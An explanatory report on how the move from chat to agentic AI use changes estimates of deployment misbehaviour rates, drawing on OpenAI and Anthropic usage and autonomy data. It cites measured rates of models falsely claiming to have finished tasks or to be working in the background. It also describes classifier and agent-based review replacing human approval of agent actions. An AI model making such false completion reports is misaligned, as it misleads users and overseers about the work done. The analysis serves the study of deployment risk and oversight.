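# How the shift from chat to agentic AI use changes estimates of deployment risk

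## What is the deployment mix, and why does a risk estimate depend on it?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes behave in ways that neither their developers nor their users want, such as inventing facts or reporting a job as finished when it is not. Developers therefore test each new model before release and estimate how often this will happen, usually as a number of failures per thousand or per hundred thousand uses. This rate depends on both the model and what people use it for. People first used these models mainly for conversation, but they now also give them long tasks, which the models carry out with tools, sometimes with nobody watching. If failures are more common in these tasks, the overall rate rises as the tasks make up a larger share of use, even if the model stays the same.

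In chat use, a person asks for something, such as a soup recipe, and the model replies with text. Nothing further happens until the person acts on it. In agentic use, the model takes actions through tools over several steps. An agent asked to arrange a dinner with four friends might search for restaurants, check a calendar, book a table and email the guests. Some definitions of an agent are stricter than others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, included only those that met stricter criteria, such as managing at least three tool calls (single requests to a piece of software) on their own and having write access to a computer. The Index also notes that chatbots often cause harm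 when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly.

Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without human direction or approval. The dinner agent has little autonomy if it shows its owner every email before sending it, and a good deal if the owner learns of the dinner only when it appears in the calendar. Staufer and colleagues use a scale based on the person's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that depends on the model's behaviour, the user's style of supervision and the product's design. The same model can therefore be much more autonomous in one household than in another.

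Permission, unlike autonomy, is what the agent is technically able to do, such as edit files, send messages or spend money. An agent that works all night but can only read one folder has a lot of autonomy and little permission. An agent that has a credit card but must wait for approval before each purchase has little autonomy and a lot of permission.

A deployment context is a kind of situation in which people use a model, described by features such as the task, the tools, the permissions and the human supervision. One example is restaurant booking with a payment card whose owner approves every purchase. Product names don't reliably identify contexts, since 12 of the 30 products in the index are chat applications with agentic tools, and people may use the same application for both chat and agentic tasks. The deployment mix is the share of all use that falls in each context at a given time.

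The misbehaviour rate is the fraction of conversations, runs or actions in a context that show some defined unwanted behaviour. If a shop's AI assistant tells 3 customers in 1,000 that it has cancelled their order when it has not, its rate for that behaviour is 0.3%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracked 20 behaviours in ChatGPT conversations, using another model to grade each final reply. It found that over two weeks in March 2026, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed a task or answered a question in about 259 of every 100,000 replies, and falsely told the user it was working in the background in about 8 of every 100,000.

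Shares of use and failure rates have to be counted in the same unit before they can be combined. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agentic run can involve hundreds of tool calls. Suppose an agent goes wrong on one action in 10,000, independently each time. Over a run of 300 actions, it has about a 3% chance of going wrong at least once, so the same agent has a failure rate of 0.01% per action and about 3% per run. Shares of use also depend on the unit. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls from its customers' traffic, and warns that the sample over-represents work that needs many calls in a row, such as programming.

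### The weighted rate

Write *c* for a deployment context, q(c) for its share of all use and p(c) for the misbehaviour rate within it. The overall rate R is then

$$R = \sum_c q(c)\,p(c)$$

where the shares q(c) add up to 1. In words: multiply each context's rate by its share of use, and add the results. One can also multiply p(c) by a severity s(c), so that a wrong bank transfer counts for more than a wrong recipe. The sums below leave severity out and count every misbehaviour alike.

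The following example and its numbers are invented. The example covers three contexts: chat, a supervised agent whose user approves its steps, and an unattended agent. The unit is one task, meaning one conversation or one agent run.

| Deployment context (invented) | Misbehaviour rate p(c) | Old share q(c) | Old contribution to R | New share q(c) | New contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
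| Chat | 0.1% | 90% | 0.090% | 50% | 0.050% |
| Supervised agent | 0.5% | 9% | 0.045% | 35% | 0.175% |
| Unattended agent | 2% | 1% | 0.020% | 15% | 0.300% |
| All use | | 100% | **0.155%** | 100% | **0.525%** |

R has more than tripled, from 0.155% to 0.525%, although the model has not changed. In a million tasks, the old mix produces 1,550 misbehaviours and the new mix produces 5,250. If total use also doubled to two million tasks, the new mix would produce 10,500 misbehaviours, but R would still be 0.525%. Unattended agents' share of all misbehaviour has risen from about 13% to 57%, while chat has gone from the largest contributor to the smallest.

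Epidemiologists know this effect well, and it appeared in early Covid-19 data. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares the share of confirmed cases that ended in death in China, up to 17 February 2020, with the share in Italy, up to 9 March. The overall rate was 2.3% in China and 4.4% in Italy, yet Italy's rate was no higher than China's in any age group. Among patients in their seventies, for example, it was 6.4% in Italy and 8% in China. Italy's overall rate was higher because its patients were older. About 60% of them were 60 or over, compared with 31% in China. If China had kept its own rate for each age group but had Italy's mix of ages, its overall rate would have been about 5.6%, even though the disease would have been no more dangerous for a patient of any given age. A model's deployment contexts correspond to the age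 groups in this example.

Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the distribution of outcomes for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. If x is the deployment context and y is whether the model misbehaves, then q(c) is P(x), and p(c) is the chance of misbehaviour under P(y|x). The formula separates how people use the model from how it behaves in each use, so we can change the first while keeping the second fixed, as the example does. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the same book illustrates covariate shift with a public smoking ban, which changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given smoking habits. The number of cancers in the country may still fall. In concept shift, by contrast,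 the chance of the outcome changes within the same kind of situation. This happened later in the Italian data, where the recorded fatality rate among patients in their seventies had risen from 6.4% to 25.8% by 26 May. Treating the move toward agents as covariate shift therefore assumes that p(c) stays the same, which could be wrong.

The size of a change in the mix is a poor measure of its effect on risk. In the invented example, moving ten percentage points of use from chat to supervised agents raises R by 0.04 points, while moving them from chat to unattended agents raises it by 0.19. If all three contexts had the same rate, changing the mix would not affect R. On catastrophic risk, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) finds no general rule that a larger difference between test and deployment conditions means a larger danger, and adds that changes in rare but consequential cases may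 matter while aggregate performance looks stable. In the same example, if unattended agents go from 1% to 2% of use at the expense of chat, R rises from 0.155% to 0.174%, which few people would notice, although misbehaviour by unattended agents has doubled. Anthropic similarly warns that most agent actions in its own data carry little risk, and that averages can obscure the few deployments that combine high risk with high autonomy.

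The mix also determines how much an error in p(c) changes R. Suppose testers estimate the unattended agent's rate at 2% when it is really 4%. Under the old mix, the true R is 0.175% rather than the estimated 0.155%, a difference of 0.02 percentage points. Under the new mix, it is 0.825% rather than 0.525%, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are also limited and lack standardisation, and certain faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

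### A safety test has a mix of its own

A set of test prompts is a sample of possible uses, so it has its own shares q(c), even if nobody chose them deliberately. Testers seldom choose prompts to resemble real use. They write prompts by hand, generate them, or take them from real traffic because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Williams and colleagues call the result "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". Testers have good reason to distort the sample, because a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a random sample of one million, and a tester who wants to see it has to search for it.

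When a test uses prompts chosen for being difficult, its failure rate is no longer an estimate of the failure rate in use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, for example, consists of real prompts that had previously drawn bad responses from a model. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed graphic violence on 16.9% of the test prompts for that category, but in only about 0.014% of its replies to ChatGPT users. For disallowed sexual content, the rates were 6.7% and 0.11%. The test rate was therefore over 1,200 times the rate in use for graphic violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor works for both. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% in the test but fell from 0.0249% to 0.0159% of replies to ChatGPT users.

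The same thing happens with the invented model. A test that draws a third of its trials from each context gives a rate of 0.87%, while a test of chat alone gives 0.1%. Both measurements are correct, but neither is the model's risk under the old mix or the new one. An evaluator who has kept the results separate by context can correct for this with importance weights (a context's share in deployment divided by its share in the tests), as long as the tests include every context in which people use the model.

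Another remedy is to build the test from real use from the start. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced one such method, called deployment simulation. Researchers take earlier conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The test therefore has the same mix of uses as the conversations it draws on. For their main forecasts, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT traffic but excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, traffic from outside developers who build on OpenAI's models, and Codex, the company's coding agent. Their rates are most representative of the traffic that remained. They add that new applications, new connections to other software and even the season can change usage, so each forecast should be read as conditional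 on the traffic in the sample.

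## How much AI use has moved from chat to agents?

In late 2026, agents still had a small share of AI users, but they already produced more text than chat did among OpenAI's business customers. At the end of September, OpenAI's two agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users, about 3% as many as ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in June, before ChatGPT Work came out, Codex alone produced 64% of the output that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT together.

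### People, tokens and tasks

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed figures. Its six authors all work for OpenAI or had contracts with it. The paper studies Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025 as a coding agent and which people now also use to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate work. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The paper compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT in three populations: individuals on personal plans, organisational users on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own workers. It counts both people and output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates.

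| Population, to 11 June 2026 | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | almost all | 99.8% |

Someone who uses both products is counted in both groups in the user column, so the shares of Codex users and ChatGPT users add up to more than 100% and don't give a deployment mix. A person who tried Codex once in four weeks also counts as much as a person who runs it all day. Token shares do add up to 100%, but they give more weight to long tasks. Under 1% of individual users account for 16.5% of tokens through Codex, so the average Codex user must use at least about 20 times as many tokens there as the average individual uses in ChatGPT.

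Estimates also depend on how the average is calculated. Among engineers in organisations outside OpenAI, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but the average engineer got only 26.8% of their tokens from it. Heavy users dominate the first figure because it pools everyone's tokens. The second averages each engineer's own share, so an engineer who asks ChatGPT two questions a month counts as much as one who works with Codex every day. For legal staff, the pooled figure was 17.6% and the average 1.9%. The gap is smaller inside OpenAI, where nearly everyone uses Codex. The pooled figure there is 99.8%, while OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts the average worker's share at more than 85% and the average engineer's at 99%.

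An estimate of total risk should be based on pooled use, because heavy users create more chances for something to go wrong, but it will then describe a fairly small group. *Enterprise signals* ranks OpenAI's enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. In June 2026, the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. A typical firm's mix could therefore be much more chat-like than one would infer from the 64%.

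In a risk estimate, each context's share of use, q(c), has to be in the same unit as its misbehaviour rate, p(c). A false report that a job is finished usually happens at the end of a task, so its rate is per task and the estimate needs each context's share of tasks. An agent can delete the wrong file at any step, so a rate per action, with shares of actions, makes more sense for that behaviour. Shares of users would suit only a rate per person, such as the chance that somebody meets at least one failure in a month, and shares of tokens are rarely the right choice because hardly anybody measures misbehaviour per token.

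An example from Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows how measures of AI use depend on the unit counted. When people write a blog post or article with Claude in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. When they produce a blog post in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session has one human prompt. The chat or Cowork conversation therefore has 13 times as many human messages, but each produces one finished post, and the Claude Code session could easily involve more tool calls.

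Token shares can still be useful after a conversion. Write t(c) for a context's share of tokens and ℓ(c) for the average number of tokens in one of its tasks. Its share of tasks is then

$$q(c) = \frac{t(c)/\ell(c)}{\sum_k t(k)/\ell(k)}$$

Each context's share of tasks is its tokens divided by the length of its typical task, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. If, purely for illustration, a Codex task produced 20 times as many output tokens as a ChatGPT conversation, Codex's 63.3% of organisational tokens would be about 8% of tasks. If the ratio were only 5, it would be about 26%. Using the invented rates from earlier, 0.1% for chat and 2% for an unattended agent, and treating all Codex use as unattended, the overall rate is 0.25% per task when agents make up 8% of tasks. Putting the token share into the formula instead would give 1.3%, about five times too high. A developer can easily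 avoid this mistake by using the average task lengths in its own logs, but an outsider without those logs would find it hard to correct.

### Are the tasks themselves getting longer?

A shift toward agents could mean more short jobs or a few very long ones, which would be different contexts. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests estimated at more than one hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The sample was 0.1% of individual users, drawn from those who let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI describes the estimates as directional rather than exact.

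These are shares of users who made at least one such request, so they can rise just because users send more requests. If each request has a 0.1% chance of being an eight-hour job, a user who sends 21 requests in a month has about a 2.1% chance of sending at least one, and a user who sends 295 has a 25.6% chance. Ordinary users are unlikely to have sent fourteen times as many requests in May as in December, so the requests probably did get harder. But the figure can't be used in the formula as the share of tasks that take eight hours, which must be much smaller than a quarter.

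The kind of work has changed too. According to *Enterprise signals*, between February and its mid-2026 edition the number of weekly enterprise Codex users grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, compared with fivefold in engineering. Some of these groups started with very few users. Coding and operating computer systems or other agents made up nearly 75% of agentic messages, while the most common use of ChatGPT was writing. Even among recruiters, operating computer systems or other agents accounted for 32% of agentic messages. A risk estimate that assumes the new users mainly write text would therefore model the wrong context.

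### The trend is not steady

Some departments at OpenAI switched to agents late, but very quickly. In January 2026, engineers already did more than half of their AI work in Codex, while legal and recruiting barely used it. Codex accounted for about 20% of output tokens in legal and recruiting by early April and about 75% within another month, during a company-wide push that included training sessions. A March measurement of how these departments divided their use between chat and agents would have been badly out of date by May. Johnston and colleagues point out that OpenAI is not a typical employer, because its staff have no limits on use and know the models well, so its figures are better evidence of how quickly a workplace can change than of when others will.

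Product launches also produce jumps in use. During the study period, OpenAI released Codex apps for Mac and Windows and opened Codex to free accounts. Some of the fivefold growth must have come from people who could not use Codex before, and that growth slows once everyone has access.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer series covering many developers. It analyses over 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. Most of the analysis runs from November 2024 to November 2025. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year, although tasks were labelled consistently only from May. The share of tokens going through reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, rose from almost nothing to over half.

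Both are indirect signs of agentic use, since people also ask programming questions in chat and use reasoning models without tools. OpenRouter also uses a different unit from OpenAI. It counts tokens, including those the model reads, and by late 2025 the average request had over 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output. An agent that rereads a large body of code before each small edit therefore adds many tokens to the total while writing few. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. At that ratio, if programming made up half of all tokens, it would make up 20–25% of requests.

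Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop, which goes further than their data support. Their evidence is mostly token shares and average lengths, and long requests raise both. The median request could be a short question even if agents consume most of the tokens.

A single large customer can visibly shift OpenRouter's data. The share of tokens from requests in which the model called a tool rose through 2025, with a conspicuous spike in May that OpenRouter's *State of AI*, the web edition of the study, attributes largely to "one sizable account". The spike is noise when following the trend, but it matters for estimating May's risk because those tool calls happened and could have gone wrong. An estimate for June would have needed to consider whether that customer was staying. Publishing the share with and without the largest accounts would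 help with both the trend and the risk estimates.

Use can also move back toward conversation. For most of 2025, programming often made up over 80% of the tokens OpenRouter users exchanged with xAI's models. In late November, the share of roleplay and other general uses grew noticeably, around the time some consumer applications began offering an xAI model for free. The free offer probably brought in many non-programmers, which would make the mix less technical even if programmers' habits stayed the same.

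Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of Claude use, shows another reversal. It classes a conversation as automated when the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmented when the user learns, works through the task with Claude or asks for feedback. In the November 2025 sample described in the January report (Anthropic, 2026), augmented use had risen to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Automated use had therefore lost ground since the September report (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic found that automated use still dominated traffic through the API, which other programs use to call the model.

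The fall is evidence against a steady increase in delegation, but it is weak evidence about how much people use agents. "Translate this document" counts as an automated request even when Claude only replies with text. An agent that edits files can also work closely with its user, which would count as augmented. Some of the people most inclined to delegate may also have left the chat service for another product.

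Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because coding was moving to the API. Claude Code, which reaches the model through the API, had become a large part of the sampled API traffic. Suppose chat and the API each handle 1,000 tasks, and 400 of the chat tasks and 600 of the API tasks are coding. If 200 coding tasks move from chat to the API, coding falls from 40% to 25% of chat tasks and rises from 60% to 67% of API tasks, but stays at 50% of all tasks. Someone who looked only at chat would wrongly conclude that people were using AI less for coding.

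The move from chat to agents also changed what counts as a task. Claude Code splits a job into smaller API calls, and Anthropic's method labels each call as a separate task. If each coding job becomes ten calls, the 200 jobs in the example are counted as 2,000 tasks, and the API appears to have gained far more work than chat lost. The misbehaviour rate per task would probably also fall, even though users are no safer, because each task is now a tenth of a job.

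Some variation in usage has nothing to do with agents. In the June 2026 report, personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Each earlier edition sampled seven days, so differences between editions may partly reflect which week Anthropic chose. The June edition sampled conversations every day, which makes such effects visible.

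### When chat and agents share a product

Most of these figures sort use by product, treating ChatGPT as chat and Codex as agentic. This division was already rough in June. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. If ChatGPT handled more than 2.8 times as many turns as Codex, which seems very likely given how many more people use it, then most of the turns that used tools were in ChatGPT. Many of those may have been simple web searches, which is why Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy. They also note that some Codex turns are pure conversation.

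ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026 as an agent for general office work, made the division harder to maintain. On 2 June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By 21 July, OpenAI was reporting a combined figure of 10 million for Codex and ChatGPT Work, nearly double the number from earlier that month, according to 鲍's *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. By late September, the combined figure was above 35 million. That is about seven times the June figure, but the June figure covers only Codex. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from people who had previously done similar work in ordinary ChatGPT.

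A fixed definition would instead understate the shift to agents. *Enterprise signals* counts only Codex tokens as agentic in its 64% figure, although it also describes ChatGPT Work as agentic AI. This makes no difference for June, but if OpenAI kept the same definition for later months, work that moved from Codex to ChatGPT Work would look like a move away from agents.

Anthropic's products have been combined in a similar way. Its June report pools chat and Cowork as "Claude conversations", and in September the company began merging the two into one product, according to the investment research firm Sacra. In a sample of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, about half fell into business operations and text-based work, and software development was a small share because developers tend to use Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office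 work nobody wants*. After the merger, a count by product would show chat users producing many more reports and presentations, even if nobody changed how they worked.

Counts of people and messages will also miss agents that start work on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that run all the time and act without a prompt. By December they were available on the $20-a-month Plus plan and on by default for enterprise workspaces, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A dot that checks its owner's calendar and email overnight may take many actions, but the owner still counts as one ChatGPT user who sent no messages during that time.

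Measuring hours of work would capture some of this. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But session hours can overstate how active agents are. Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, so an hour of session time may contain only twelve minutes of activity, and an agent has little opportunity to do damage while it waits for approval.

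The better solution is for developers to record the deployment context of each task, including its tools, permissions and supervision, because these details still apply if a product is renamed. Developers can still publish figures by product, but they don't have to estimate risk from them.

### Use that the companies cannot see

The Codex study compares Codex with ChatGPT and leaves out the agents that other businesses build on OpenAI's API. Anthropic's Economic Index includes API traffic, but only what customers send directly to Anthropic, not what reaches Claude through another company's cloud service. Neither company can follow a user to a competitor, so when a programmer gives up ChatGPT for Claude Code, neither dataset records that person's move from chat to agents.

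Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to observe. They accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and people used them differently from the large commercial models. About 52% of their tokens went to roleplay and perhaps 15–20% to programming, so OpenAI's organisational figures should not be applied to them. OpenRouter's data may not represent open-weight use as a whole either, because its users are mostly people who chose to pay for access through a single service. Aubakirova and colleagues note that people often run small models on their own machines, where no central provider can count the use. The task labels also come from about 0.25% of prompts and responses, all from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount.

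Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with activity by coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study of Claude Code. This public data supports the direction of the companies' internal figures without relying on their logs of conversations. However, this measure counts projects, so a project in which an agent corrected one line counts as much as one that agents wrote entirely. It also misses agents' work on email, spreadsheets and calendars, which leaves no such public trace.

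## How much autonomy and permission do people give agents?

One person may read and approve each command a coding agent runs, while another gives the same agent a task and comes back an hour later. A risk estimate that groups both as "agentic use" will miss changes in how closely people supervise their agents. During 2026, users approved fewer of their agents' steps, partly by choice and partly because developers changed the default settings. There is less evidence on how well people supervise agents in other ways, and less still on what those agents are technically able to do.

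### How long agents work on their own

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured working time and interruptions in Claude Code, where it could follow sessions from start to finish. To look at a wider range of agents, it used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on its API. It could see these calls only separately, not as part of whole sessions.

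In Claude Code, a turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to around 42 minutes. A 45-minute turn contains as much working time as 60 median turns, so these rare turns affect a rate per action more than a rate per turn.

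Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model, or one that divides the work among several subagents, finishes the same job sooner. It also depends on who is using the tool. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and new users tend to give it less freedom, so their short turns could keep the median steady even if established users' turns were getting longer. Anthropic suggests that the decline after mid-January came partly from this influx and partly from people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it along with better models.

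*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern outside Anthropic, in almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, which ran from January to September 2026, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The median stayed fairly steady, while the longest turns fluctuated. The volunteers work on public projects, and about 16% of all sessions come from work on the logging tool itself, so the ten-minute difference from Anthropic's figure is poor evidence that the longest turns are getting longer.

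Turn length also doesn't show when people run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues added up the running time of all the Codex turns that each user started in a day. On 11 June 2026, the total was 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee and about 71 hours at the 99th percentile, where it had risen nearly 88% since 7 April. Over an eight-hour working day, 71 hours is almost nine hours of agent work per hour, so nobody could follow all of it as it ran. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once during the week studied, although running time at the 99th percentile grew by roughly 25% among organisational users and 50% among individuals.

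### Delegating more of the same work

An agent can run for a long time on a plan that its user worked out in detail, so it helps to know who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

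Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about five when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and twelve when the user seemed to be an expert. The gap is partly because experts do different work. After the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over four steps, much less than the raw difference of 140%.

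The June 2026 Economic Index report separates the kind of work from the degree of delegation more directly. It compares Claude Code with chat and Cowork by rating how much Claude decides on its own, from 1 to 5. The measure dates from January, when Anthropic began asking Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts. Translations and calculations score low because the request largely determines the answer, while websites and games score high because they leave many choices open. On average, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork.

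Such a gap can come from two places. For each kind of output *o*, write a(o) for average autonomy and w(o) for the output's share of conversations, with subscript 1 for Claude Code and 0 for chat and Cowork. A standard way to split the gap is

$$A_1-A_0=\sum_o \bar w(o)\,[a_1(o)-a_0(o)]+\sum_o \bar a(o)\,[w_1(o)-w_0(o)]$$

where A is overall average autonomy and a bar marks the average of the two products' values. The first sum holds the mix of outputs fixed and counts the extra delegation on each kind. The second holds delegation fixed and counts the change in the mix. Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of the gap, or 0.25 points, to more delegation on the same kind of output, and the remaining third, or 0.12 points, to a different mix of outputs.

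The blog posts mentioned earlier illustrate the first kind of difference. They took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork and one prompt in Claude Code. The requests were similar, but Claude Code users left more of the work to Claude. A developer who defined deployment contexts only by output would put both uses in the same context and miss most of the difference in autonomy.

The choice of model explains only part of the 0.37-point gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a smaller model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. These figures compare products over the same period, so they don't show how quickly delegation is growing. Cowork is also an agent, so the 0.37-point gap doesn't measure the difference between agents and pure chat.

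Users' reports also suggest that the task is a poor predictor of how closely people supervise agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation could reflect how each developer treats particular activities, or noise. A context labelled "software testing" would therefore include levels of supervision ranging from watching every step to watching almost none.

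### Less supervision, or a different kind?

When Anthropic collected the data for its February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, though some users may just have been changing a default they never liked. Very heavy users may also have differed from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by mid-February took an average of about five a day.

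The overall auto-approval rate also depends on the mix of users. If newcomers and veterans each run half of all sessions, about 30% of sessions are fully auto-approved. If newcomers' share grows to three-quarters, the rate falls to 25%, even if neither group becomes more cautious.

Interruptions also increased with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently rather than less, watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of checking each step in advance.

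This is plausible, but interruptions per turn can also rise without closer supervision if turns contain more actions. Suppose a new user's turns each contain five actions and an experienced user's contain ten. If they interrupt 5% and 9% of turns respectively, the new user steps in once per 100 actions and the experienced user 0.9 times. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

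Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less simply because there was less to correct.

Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions stayed roughly stable at about 4.5% of turns from January to September. Over much of that period, the share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the code that users committed (saved to the project) rose from under 20% to over 50%. Users also corrected the agent or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Because these objections come after the agent has finished its turn, they can lead it to fix a bug or a bad draft, but they come too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

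Agents can also stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. In the SWE-chat sessions, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The two studies may have counted questions differently, so it is risky to assume that an agent will ask before it does harm.

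Wu and colleagues' survey of developers provides evidence for both readings. 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they used more safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but they count against the idea that people make up for extra autonomy with closer checks.

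People seem to check plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the survey, 65% of developers said they intervene when an agent misunderstands the task, compared with 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users therefore probably supervise differently, focusing more on the work's direction and results. That can stop an agent from building the wrong thing, but it is much less likely to catch one destructive command during a long run.

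### When approval stops being the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The user has to approve actions again only if the classifier blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on these plans. New users now start without manual approval, which many earlier users gave up only after hundreds of sessions.

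OpenAI had added a similar option, Auto-review, to Codex in April. Until then, users had to choose between frequent approval requests and full access (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). With Auto-review, a second agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, a restricted area in which it can work freely. Sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval.

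These changes make approval figures hard to compare over time. The number of sessions without human approval would probably jump after 14 August, even if users felt no differently about their agents. That count would also combine sessions that have an automated check with sessions that have none. Developers should treat manual approval, automated review and no review as three different contexts.

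Whether the new default raises risk depends on how many dangerous actions people were stopping before. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through without thinking. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

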